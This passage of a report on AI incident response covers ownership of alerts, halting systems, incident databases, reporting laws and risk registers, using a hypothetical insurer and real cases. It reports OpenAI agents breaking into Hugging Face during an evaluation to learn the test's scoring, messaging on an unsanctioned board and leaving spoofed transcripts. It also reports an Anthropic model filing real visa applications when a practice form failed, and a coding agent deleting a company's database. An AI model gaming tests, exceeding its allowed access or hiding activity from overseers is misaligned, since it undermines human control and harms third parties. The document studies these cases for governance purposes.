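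Single cases are still good evidence on some points. One crash is enough to prove that a company can leave a distracted operator as its last safeguard, and one deletion that a backup can disappear along with the original. It is also clear without a comparison group that a token without the power to delete could not have deleted PocketOS's database. A comparison group matters when an organisation has to decide what to fix first, since narrowing every token, testing every backup and naming a deputy for every manager all take staff time. Near misses can help with that decision. If the insurer records each time a reviewer's absence left claims unchecked, including when no claim was wrong, it will learn how often the lapse occurs as well as how serious the consequences can be.

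## What happens after a failure is noticed

A failure can keep causing harm after someone notices it. Suppose a checker takes eight weeks to spot that the insurer's outdated policy document is causing about 50 wrong refusals a week for burst pipes in garages and sheds. By then about 400 policyholders have received a wrong refusal, and about ten more will receive one each working day until the insurer assigns the problem to someone, diagnoses it and stops it. Organisations tend to lose time at each of these stages in a typical way.

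### Who owns the alert, and who may stop the system

The checker might report the pattern to a shared mailbox that six people read. Each of them can reasonably assume that a colleague is dealing with it, and a three-day delay results in 30 more wrong refusals.

Organisations often make responsibility clear at the top but not where alerts arrive. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), a survey of senior executives in Europe and the Middle East, 98% reported that responsibility for AI risk was formally assigned at board level. They agreed much less on which role is accountable for harm caused by AI agents. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Assigning responsibility to the board doesn't ensure that anyone reads incoming alerts. The remedy is a named person on duty, with a deputy who gets the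 alert automatically if nobody acknowledges it within, say, an hour.

Even a diligent owner may lack the authority to stop the system. At the insurer, only the operations director can switch it off, and she will hesitate, because staff would then have to decide 10,000 claims a week by hand, which is 2,500 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Pausing the system only for garage and shed claims would leave staff about 50 claims a week to decide by hand, or 12.5 hours of work.

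An organisation that can pause one kind of decision can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence. Suppose the insurer lets any reviewer pause a category of this size for a day, and only one pause in five turns out to be justified. Five pauses would take 12.5 staff hours and prevent ten wrong refusals, which seems worthwhile.

ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked its European respondents how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of these respondents, 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour. Some of those who did not know may not work closely with the systems, but a colleague might well call them during an incident.

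### Faults that do not repeat

Engineers usually start diagnosing a software fault by reproducing it. This works because most programs give the same output for the same input. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a claim on one run and accept it on the next.

Suppose the insurer's model misreads a particular exclusion in 5% of runs. An engineer would have to run the claim 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, so failing to reproduce an error is a poor reason to dismiss a complaint about a language model. Repairs are hard to confirm for the same reason. If the engineer changed the instructions and the change did nothing, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the next 20 runs.

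The garage and shed refusals would be easy to reproduce if the insurer had saved the document the system consulted, along with the claim and the answer.

Diagnosis is harder when the model belongs to a supplier, because the deployer cannot inspect it and the supplier may have replaced the version that made the error. In IBM's survey, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in their governance of vendors' and partners' AI, and only 21% continuously monitored risks from third-party AI. IBM's *AI investment in UKI is set to surge* (2026) reports that 62% of 130 technology leaders in the UK and Ireland were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control.

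A deployer in this position can still keep its own logs. Before anything goes wrong, it can also negotiate for advance notice of changes, an emergency contact who answers at weekends, and access to the previous version for some months after an update.

### Restoring the system and repairing its decisions

When a new release causes problems, engineers normally go back to the old one. OpenAI began doing this within days of its sycophantic ChatGPT update, but it owned the model and still had the earlier version. A deployer may find that its supplier has withdrawn the old version, or that its own staff have since rewritten their instructions to suit the new one. Such obstacles may partly explain why Microsoft took longer to mitigate incidents in its generative AI services than in its others.

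The old version may also be no better. Every version of the insurer's model would refuse garage and shed claims, because the fault is in the document. Restoring last month's model would waste time, and if complaints happened to dip that week, managers might conclude that the change had fixed the problem.

Correcting the document stops new wrong refusals but does not reverse the 400 already sent. The insurer can search its refusals for garages and sheds and decide those claims again, which takes about 100 hours. If the model had instead been misreading an exclusion at random, the insurer would have to re-examine all 9,600 refusals from the eight weeks to find the wrong ones, which would take 2,400 hours.

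By then, some of the harm cannot be undone. A policyholder may have borrowed money to fix the pipe, or left it unfixed and lost whatever was in the shed.

### Telling people, and recording the lesson

The insurer could correct the 400 decisions without explaining why. That would save it some embarrassment, but it would not hear about the loan or the ruined contents, and it would not reach people who were put off claiming when a neighbour's claim failed. A letter to everyone with the new cover would reach those people as well as the ones whose decisions were corrected.

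Companies have understandable reasons to delay disclosing a failure, since an admission may invite lawsuits and information from the first days is often wrong. An early letter can avoid most of these problems by stating what the company has confirmed, what it is still checking and when it will write again. Staying silent is also legally risky, particularly where the law sets a deadline for reporting to an authority.

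Once an incident is no longer urgent, organisations easily forget to record what they learned. In IBM's survey, 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior management in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that an organisation with an unchanged policy may still have changed its software or its training. The insurer's best response would be to add a garage claim to its tests and to delay any new cover until someone has updated the document. Neither step requires a new governance policy, so the insurer would fall within the 60% that left theirs unchanged, even though it had learned from the failure.

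OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which learning from failures worked much as it should. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

### Cruise and the 45-second video

The Cruise accident of October 2023 is unusually well documented because a company's handling of it did as much damage to the company as the crash. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what happened afterwards, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Its findings and the later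 actions of American authorities give this timeline:

- 2 October 2023: A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. By Cruise's own account, the car took the collision for a side impact, pulled forward about 20 feet and dragged her with it.
- 3 October: More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the day's first meeting with officials, Quinn Emanuel found. Staff relied on a 45-second video to reveal it. Regulators received only part of the video because of "internet connectivity issues", as Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports.
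- 24 October: California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis* attributes this to Cruise's failure to disclose certain details in its first meetings with regulators.
- 25 January 2024: Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's 195-page report and revealed that the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.
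- September 2024: Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- November 2024: The Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and would pay a $500,000 fine. The report had left out the dragging.
- December 2024: GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Within hours, the company had footage of the worst part of the accident and many people who understood it, but it failed to tell the regulators. An employee could have said in one sentence, without relying on an internet connection, that the car had dragged the woman after hitting her. When so many people know a fact and all of them expect a video to convey it, it is easy for nobody to check that the video did so.

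Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception by Cruise and blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). That conclusion warrants caution, partly because both Cruise and GM were clients of the law firm, as Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Smith adds that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Cruise also later admitted more than its lawyers had found. News coverage is not a reliable substitute for the report. Dan Luu, who made notes on the report, suspected that four of the five news stories he had seen were written by people who had not read it.

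The car's own behaviour shows why it can be dangerous to mitigate a failure before diagnosing it correctly. The car pulled over, which is a sensible automatic response to a minor side impact because it clears the road, but a person was under the car and the movement injured them further. Designers of other automatic safeguards face the same problem, because a response that is safe after one kind of failure may be harmful after another.

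### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside investigation that OpenAI invited, describes an attack that lasted several days. The people running the evaluation either noticed it late or could not stop it quickly. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. A lack of traces was therefore not the reason the attack lasted so long.

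OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and it changed its controls in several steps. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the changes OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes it had made by November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Last day of the period that OpenAI opened to outside investigators, which suggests that the attack had ended by then |
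| 18 August | OpenAI announces tighter isolation, network access and permissions in its research systems, and pauses its largest planned training run of one kind |
| 26 August | The outside investigators publish their findings |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gains limited internet access |
| 1 October | That pause ends |
| November | OpenAI reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and describes a central system for halting jobs |

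The September event came a month after OpenAI had announced tighter network access. The two incidents may have had different causes, and some of the August measures may not yet have been in place. Even so, an announced remedy can't be assumed to work. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, which can reveal gaps before they cause an accident.

Explanations changed as well as controls. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test they were taking. After six days at OpenAI, the outside investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. This affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would do little to deter an agent that was after the scoring method. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts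 the investigators examined were spoofed, so an investigator who trusted every log would have misunderstood part of what happened.

Outsiders learned only what OpenAI's terms allowed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the web forum LessWrong criticised the company for taking credit for an independent review under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a transport accident, with a law to require it if necessary.

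### What a 35-second halt can do

OpenAI's new central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is much faster than the half hour that a fifth of ISACA's respondents could promise, but OpenAI is stopping jobs on its own computers, and many of those respondents presumably depend on a supplier.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to halt. If an attack has run for three days by then, the halt accounts for about 0.01% of the total time, so a faster halt would achieve almost nothing. Earlier detection would achieve much more, but it is expensive. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the safeguards need a lot of computing power. TechSpot (2026) cites estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

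Some harm, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happens too fast for a person to halt the model in time. Commands the model has already sent to other computers may also keep running after a halt, and someone has to find and cancel them.

For slower failures, a fast halt is valuable partly because it makes it easier to act on a suspicion. An engineer who can stop one job in 35 seconds, and restart it as easily, loses little if the suspicion is wrong. If stopping meant shutting down a whole cluster of computers for a day, the same engineer would probably look for more evidence first.

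### How many organisations are prepared

The surveys mostly cover whether a process exists, so they provide little evidence of how many organisations have a tested plan. BSI, the British standards body, has published some of the most widely quoted figures. Its *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year, the headline result of BSI's wider research, and that only 38% had a programme for governing AI.

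*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that 47% of businesses have a formal process for managing AI incidents, a figure it attributes to BSI. If this figure and the 75% in the title describe the same businesses, at least 28% of them had a failure and no formal process for handling it (75% plus the 53% without a process, minus 100%).

The 47% may be a mistake, however. A year earlier, in 2025, BSI published the same percentage for a different question, whether businesses control AI through formal processes at all. Only 29% of businesses in that study had a process for managing AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. That share could have risen to 47% within a year, but a mislabelled number would explain the match equally well. Until the figure can be checked against BSI's own wording, the evidence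 supports only "fewer than half".

BSI certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to ITWeb's *Businesses 'sleepwalking' into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness*. It therefore has an interest in the subject, since more businesses may want a certificate if they look unprepared.

IBM sells AI systems and consulting, so it gains if executives worry about governance but keep buying AI. But its survey is large and its design is public. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 80% who reported an incident meant one that had reached senior leaders, and the definition ranged from an agent's failure to a security breach. The high figure could therefore mean that incidents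 are common, or that these companies are good at reporting them to senior leaders.

Another IBM study, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), found that firms in the UK and Ireland reported an average of 54 incidents a year involving AI agents. Of these, 16%, or about nine per firm, were severe and took more than four hours to contain. The figures are technology leaders' own estimates from a global survey of 2,000, and few people could count such events accurately from memory.

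The lowest figure comes from Germany, where only about one company in ten has procedures for AI-specific security incidents, according to a news agency report, *Firmen zumeist nicht speziell für KI-Angriffe gewappnet* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency and the association of the country's technical inspection firms commissioned the survey of around 500 companies. The figure overstates the problem, because only about half of the companies use AI, as The Munich Eye's *German companies unprepared for AI-based cyber attacks* reports. If companies without AI have no such procedures, the share among those that use it is closer to one in five. Some of the other AI users may sensibly handle AI incidents under their general security plan.

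### Guides and rehearsals

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide, covers several of the gaps described above. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, prepare for failures in suppliers' systems and inform affected communities about incidents. It sets no time limits, so an insurer that took a month to pause its garage claims could still say it followed the framework.

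Guides specifically for AI incidents tend to focus on security. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, concentrates on attacks such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. It is less useful to an insurer whose problem began with an outdated document rather than an attack.

Rehearsing a response plan should expose its gaps with less harm than a real incident would, but nobody seems to have measured whether rehearsals shorten AI incidents. The nearest evidence is about data breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2023 found that organisations with a response team and a tested plan took an average of 252 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 306 days for organisations with neither.

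The 54-day difference is encouraging, but rehearsals may not have caused all of it. IBM did not randomly assign organisations to rehearse, and those that test their plans probably also spend more on monitoring and staff, which would shorten breaches anyway. IBM also sells incident response services, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The figures combine the time taken to detect a breach with the time taken to contain it, and a rehearsal that begins with an alert can hardly speed up detection.

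Rehearsal probably transfers best to the parts of the response that have little to do with AI, where problems include out-of-date contact lists, missing permissions and backups that will not restore. The insurer could test for these in an afternoon. A manager would send the person on duty a realistic report of wrong refusals, without warning, and record how long someone takes to acknowledge it, pause that category in a test copy of the system, and produce a list of affected policyholders. If the list takes three days because the logs do not record which document the system consulted, the insurer has found a gap that a policy review would not have revealed.

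It should repeat the drill when the deputy is on duty, and once by calling the supplier's emergency number, since the contact listed in the contract may not answer. The decision to stop the live system is the hardest part to rehearse. Pausing claims in a drill has no consequences, but in a real incident a manager has to do it while the backlog grows and the evidence is still uncertain.

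## Incident databases and reporting duties

When an insurer traces a series of wrong refusals to an outdated document, other insurers can learn from the finding only if someone makes it public. Three public databases collect accounts of AI failures, mostly from the press. Laws that require companies to report incidents to an authority are newer and cover far fewer events.

### How three databases collect cases

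The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of its most active contributors. It accepts reports of harm and near misses, including unproven allegations. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in news media. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it has caused harm, and classes events that might have led to harm as hazards.

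These methods produce very different totals. In 2025 the mostly automated OECD monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to the trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that pace, it added more reports in four months than the 1,140 incidents AIID had compiled since it began.

All three databases depend on a failure becoming public, and the AIAAIC definition makes this a condition. A journalist can report a car crash or a chatbot's mistake without seeing company records. Lawsuits are easier still to report, because they produce documents and people willing to talk. Fifty wrongly refused insurance claims a week, spread across a country, produce neither unless the policyholders complain and somebody connects the complaints.

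Large companies also dominate the record. When researchers matched AIID incidents to companies listed in the United States, 238 of the 307 matches involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft. Press attention may explain only part of this, since companies with billions of users also have more opportunities to fail.

Early news stories can be wrong, too. The first reports about the deleted Swedish television series attributed the deletion to AI, and a database that logged them would have recorded an AI incident, but the broadcaster later found human error.

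### Counts without a denominator

A count of AI incidents cannot be turned into a rate because nobody records how many systems are in use or how many decisions they make. Road-safety statisticians can calculate a crash rate because they have a figure for miles driven.

Ranking companies by their number of recorded incidents can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for a large company whose system handled four billion requests, and two for a small company whose system handled 20 million. The small company had ten times as many recorded incidents per request. If journalists also noticed one in ten of the large company's incidents but only one in a hundred of the small company's, the small company's actual incident rate would be 100 times the large company's.

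Trends have the same weakness. If entries double in a year while use triples, the rate of entries per use has fallen by a third, even though a chart of entries would look alarming.

There is no agreed definition of a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people a little, should count once or many times. The insurer's 400 wrong refusals could be one incident or 400. An analyst who adds up entries from several databases may also count the same event two or three times.

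### What 9,705 entries report about responses

Popchanovska and colleagues used all three databases to study what organisations and others reportedly do after an AI incident. They took 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor, and used one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses described in each article and then sorted them into 32 types, with at most five types per entry.

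The model found no reported response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault lost nine more, which left 6,893 to classify. The share with no reported response ranged from 5% in AIID to 35% in the OECD monitor. The model was instructed to answer "no response" when an article did not describe an AI incident as well, so some of the 2,803 entries may not be about incidents.

Popchanovska and colleagues used a scheme for sorting safeguards that other researchers had built from published guidance. It had no separate categories for some of what the articles described, so they added four. The table gives the share of classified entries in each of the four, with the range across the three databases.

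| Added category | Example | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory action | A court fines lawyers for invented citations | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restricting the system | A company switches off a chatbot feature | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market measures | A company compensates a customer | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | A company publicly rejects responsibility | 3.3–4.4% |

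The low figure for denial is not reassuring, because the news media report explicit denials but seldom report that a company has said nothing or delayed. Legal action is probably overstated because it tends to get news coverage, while changes to models or internal policies are probably understated because companies rarely announce them.

The labels are reasonably consistent but far from exact. Another language model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their articles and judged 87% faithful. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27%, and each agreed more with GPT-5-mini than with the other person. The people and the model had seen only the names of the categories, not their definitions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels fit the definitions.

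Some labels are odd. One "denial" label came from an article about a protest at a company event, where an executive told the protester, "I heard your protest, thank you." An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a man a murderer was labelled a "restriction" because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product.

The study by Popchanovska and colleagues records what articles reported, and nobody checked whether the responses happened or worked. The technology site CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. The study counts an announced commitment as a response and leaves the question of effectiveness to later work. An insurer therefore can't use its figures to decide whether to copy the most common response.

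### Oversight, monitoring and training as causes

The study of responses sorts what people did after incidents, so an organisation deciding where to spend money cannot use it to find out how many incidents began with a careless review, a missing alert or an untrained user. Its category for training and support appears in 11% to 17% of entries, but it combines staff training with hiring moderators and counselling victims. A company may also retrain its staff because that is the cheapest visible response, whatever caused the failure.

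The databases' own labels are little help in estimating what share of incidents are operational failures. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIID hosts several classification schemes, and none covers every entry. One records technical causes, such as biased data. Another records whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional and when it happened. Under that scheme, a reviewer's skimming of a file and a manager's failure to set an alert would probably both be labelled human, unintentional and after deployment. Bajaj's scheme has an operational class, but its incidents are partly composite, so it can't give a reliable share either.

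CNET told readers that a human editor had checked its AI-written articles before publication, yet it eventually issued corrections to more than half of them. Human review clearly let many errors through, but the incident database entries on the case do not show whether the editors had too little time, trusted the tool too much or did not know what to look for. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

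In a California case against an insurer, lawyers filed a brief with citations that AI tools had made up. The judge asked for an explanation, but the lawyers did not check the revised brief properly, and it still contained false citations. The two law firms had to pay $31,000. The database entries do not record what the lawyers had learned about AI or who was supposed to verify the brief.

Sources often give too little detail to identify the organisation involved. Of 1,389 AIID incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, 398 name only individuals or generic actors, and researchers could not identify the organisation with enough confidence in another 400. Together these make up 57% of the total. Nobody can request a staff rota from an unidentified company. Internal records such as Microsoft's are much better evidence because they show whether a person or a monitor reported each incident.

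One of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes already lets annotators mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential". If they could mark lapsed oversight, missing monitoring and poor user training the same way, with a third option for "cannot tell", the database would at least show how often incident records lack information about these causes.

### Incidents in company filings

Listed companies have to tell investors about important events, so their filings might fill some of the gaps left by the press. To test this, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 US-listed companies and searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

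| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. An investor could read that a company's AI might cause harm without learning that it already had.

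Financial losses and lawsuits seem to distinguish the few disclosed incidents from the rest. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment linked to the suspension of Cruise. No company specifically disclosed any of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI or the 70 involving misinformation or other harmful content.

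The search looks sound. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed, so a miss rate above about 7% is unlikely. The category for legal consequences is less reliable because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications.

The 1.3% covers only incidents that reached AIID, named an organisation and could be traced to a listed company, so it is not the disclosure rate for all AI incidents. A missing disclosure does not imply that a company broke the law, because companies must disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The insurer's 400 wrong refusals, at $2,000 each, would come to $800,000, which a large company could reasonably treat as immaterial. Companies may also have described an incident in a press release or on a website that the study did not search.

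*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission define material AI incidents. Its examples include major outages, systematic model failures and errors that require widespread correction for customers. The last might cover the insurer, depending on what counts as widespread. But even a much fuller filing would be written for investors, who need to know the cost of a failure more than which reviewer had no time to read the file.

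### Reporting duties in December 2026

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to an authority. Only California's is fully in force.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
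| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The amendments of July 2026 to the EU AI Act postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties attached to them, but left the other dates unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026. The duty may therefore have begun, but because the definition of high-risk systems does not yet apply, it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

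A separate provision, Article 55, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Its scope is disputed. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post for a training company, argues that OpenAI reported an incident that the Act may not have covered. The European Commission can also ask companies about incidents directly. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

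The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list older rules that may apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. If the insurer's system exposed a policyholder's medical file, the insurer might have to tell her, but none of the listed rules would require it to tell her that the system had misread the file.

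Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October 2026 the White House's new task force on advanced AI said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force also put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training.

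### Near misses and operational failures outside the law

Under the EU definition, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses therefore do not qualify.

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition, replacing an earlier draft that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

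Most of the operational failures in earlier sections would fall outside all three laws. PocketOS lost its database to a coding agent, which is not a high-risk system under the EU Act, and nobody was hurt. The insurer is a deployer, not a frontier developer, and the EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims for burst pipes. Even a fatal crash like the one in Tempe would not be covered by Article 73, because the Act leaves motor vehicles largely to their own safety rules, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

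Hoefer describes an episode that could have gone unreported without breaking these laws. In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The episode does not seem to fit California's definition, because it caused no injury and threatened no catastrophe. Yet it exposed the same weakness as the Trajectory Labs tests, in which agents could reach a live website from what should have been a closed exercise.

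Discrimination is the operational failure most likely to count as a serious incident in the EU, because the definition includes breaches of fundamental rights. But an employer that never looks at its hiring results in aggregate may not find any discrimination to report.

The reporting deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, so a failure can go undetected for two months without anyone missing a 15-day deadline. A company with poor monitoring will also have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring.

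### The case for wider reporting

Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used scheme for doing so. Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. Suppose 300 insurers each let a policy document go out of date twice a year. Of these 600 lapses, staff catch 570 before any wrong letter goes out. The other 30 cause wrong refusals, and the press reports three. If insurers reported even a fifth of the lapses, the record would contain 120 cases instead of three.

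The 114 near misses among them would also show what prevented harm, which accounts of disasters rarely can. If reviewing a weekly sample of refusals caught most of the lapses and automated alerts caught almost none, other insurers would know which method to pay for. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that report voluntarily probably check more carefully than those that don't.

A bill before the US Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before any harm occurs, according to Merken and Scarcella. The bill seems to be aimed at what models do, so a failure to cover a manager's medical leave would still go unrecorded.

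A report also contains only what the company knows and chooses to write. METR, which examined the Hugging Face break-in, has therefore called for independent investigations of root causes. An agency with power to demand records, as the investigators in Tempe had, could find out how long reviewers had for each file. But inquiries that thorough are slow, so an agency could complete only a few. Choosing some cases at random, including near misses, would prevent the famous ones from taking up all its time.

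### Cost, over-reporting and confidentiality

If 5,000 deployers each reported two near misses a week, an agency would receive 520,000 reports a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy about 50 people full time. Most reports would describe something trivial, and the readers would be as prone to approval fatigue as any reviewer. The burden would fall disproportionately on small companies, because a firm without a compliance department would lose half a day's work to a three-hour form that such a department could handle easily.

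Reporting regular totals would take much less work. Each quarter the insurer could report that its system had made 130,000 decisions, and that staff had checked a random 1,300 of them and found 26 wrong. Reporting these figures would take perhaps an hour and would supply the denominator for an error rate, which every public database lacks. But the totals would provide little information about causes, and the error rate would be only as reliable as the checking. Publishing the totals by company could also penalise the companies that looked hardest for errors.

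Confidentiality is a harder problem than cost. According to an essay on the AI Incident Database's site, a detailed and honest account of a failure would help an opposing lawyer, so the companies that understand their failures best are the most reluctant to write them down. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. The non-profit MITRE opened a confidential reporting channel in 2025, but it was designed for attacks such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice.

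NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots and other aviation staff since the 1970s, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Lawmakers could give AI reports similar protection by keeping them out of court. Nobody would lose much by this after a near miss, but a policyholder whose claim for a flooded shed was wrongly refused may need the insurer's own account to prove her case.

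One compromise would be to protect only reports of near misses and to leave the underlying logs open to the courts in every case. But companies would then have a reason to describe minor harm as a near miss, and existing definitions differ on what separates the two.

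## How risk registers record operational failures

A risk register lists what could go wrong in an organisation's own work, unlike an incident database, which collects what went wrong at other organisations. A typical entry gives the risk's cause, safeguards, owner and next review date. It also includes ratings for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, which are multiplied to give a score.

Many organisations score each risk twice, once as if they had no safeguards and once with the safeguards in place. For example, an insurer might rate wrong refusals 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, a score of 16. Because people review the refusals, it then lowers the likelihood to 2, which gives a final score of 8. This reduction depends entirely on how well the reviewers check, but the entry does not record that, so the final score would be 8 whether they caught 60% of errors or 15%.

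### Public catalogues and standards

A public catalogue lists risks that any organisation might face, so it has no owners, limits or ratings for a particular company. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines 65 earlier classifications into a database of 1,612 risks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The subdomain closest to lapsed oversight is "overreliance and unsafe use", which contains 4% of the risks and also covers emotional dependence on chatbots. No subdomain is named for monitoring, incident response or user training. The "governance failure" subdomain is mainly about regulation that falls behind AI development.

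Operational failures are hard to find because the subdomains mostly describe kinds of harm. An unread alert can lead to discrimination, a privacy leak or false information, so it has no obvious subdomain. Slattery and colleagues found that broad causes such as "diffusion of responsibility" did not fit with narrower categories, and built a separate scheme for causes. Neither that scheme nor the similar labels in the AI Incident Database distinguish a rushed reviewer from a missing alert.

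The repository's percentages show how often writers discuss a risk, not how often it happens. Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries, twice as many as overreliance, but a system that decides insurance claims has few chances to produce toxic content. Popchanovska and colleagues also criticise the repository for focusing on model developers and often overlooking what smaller deployers need.

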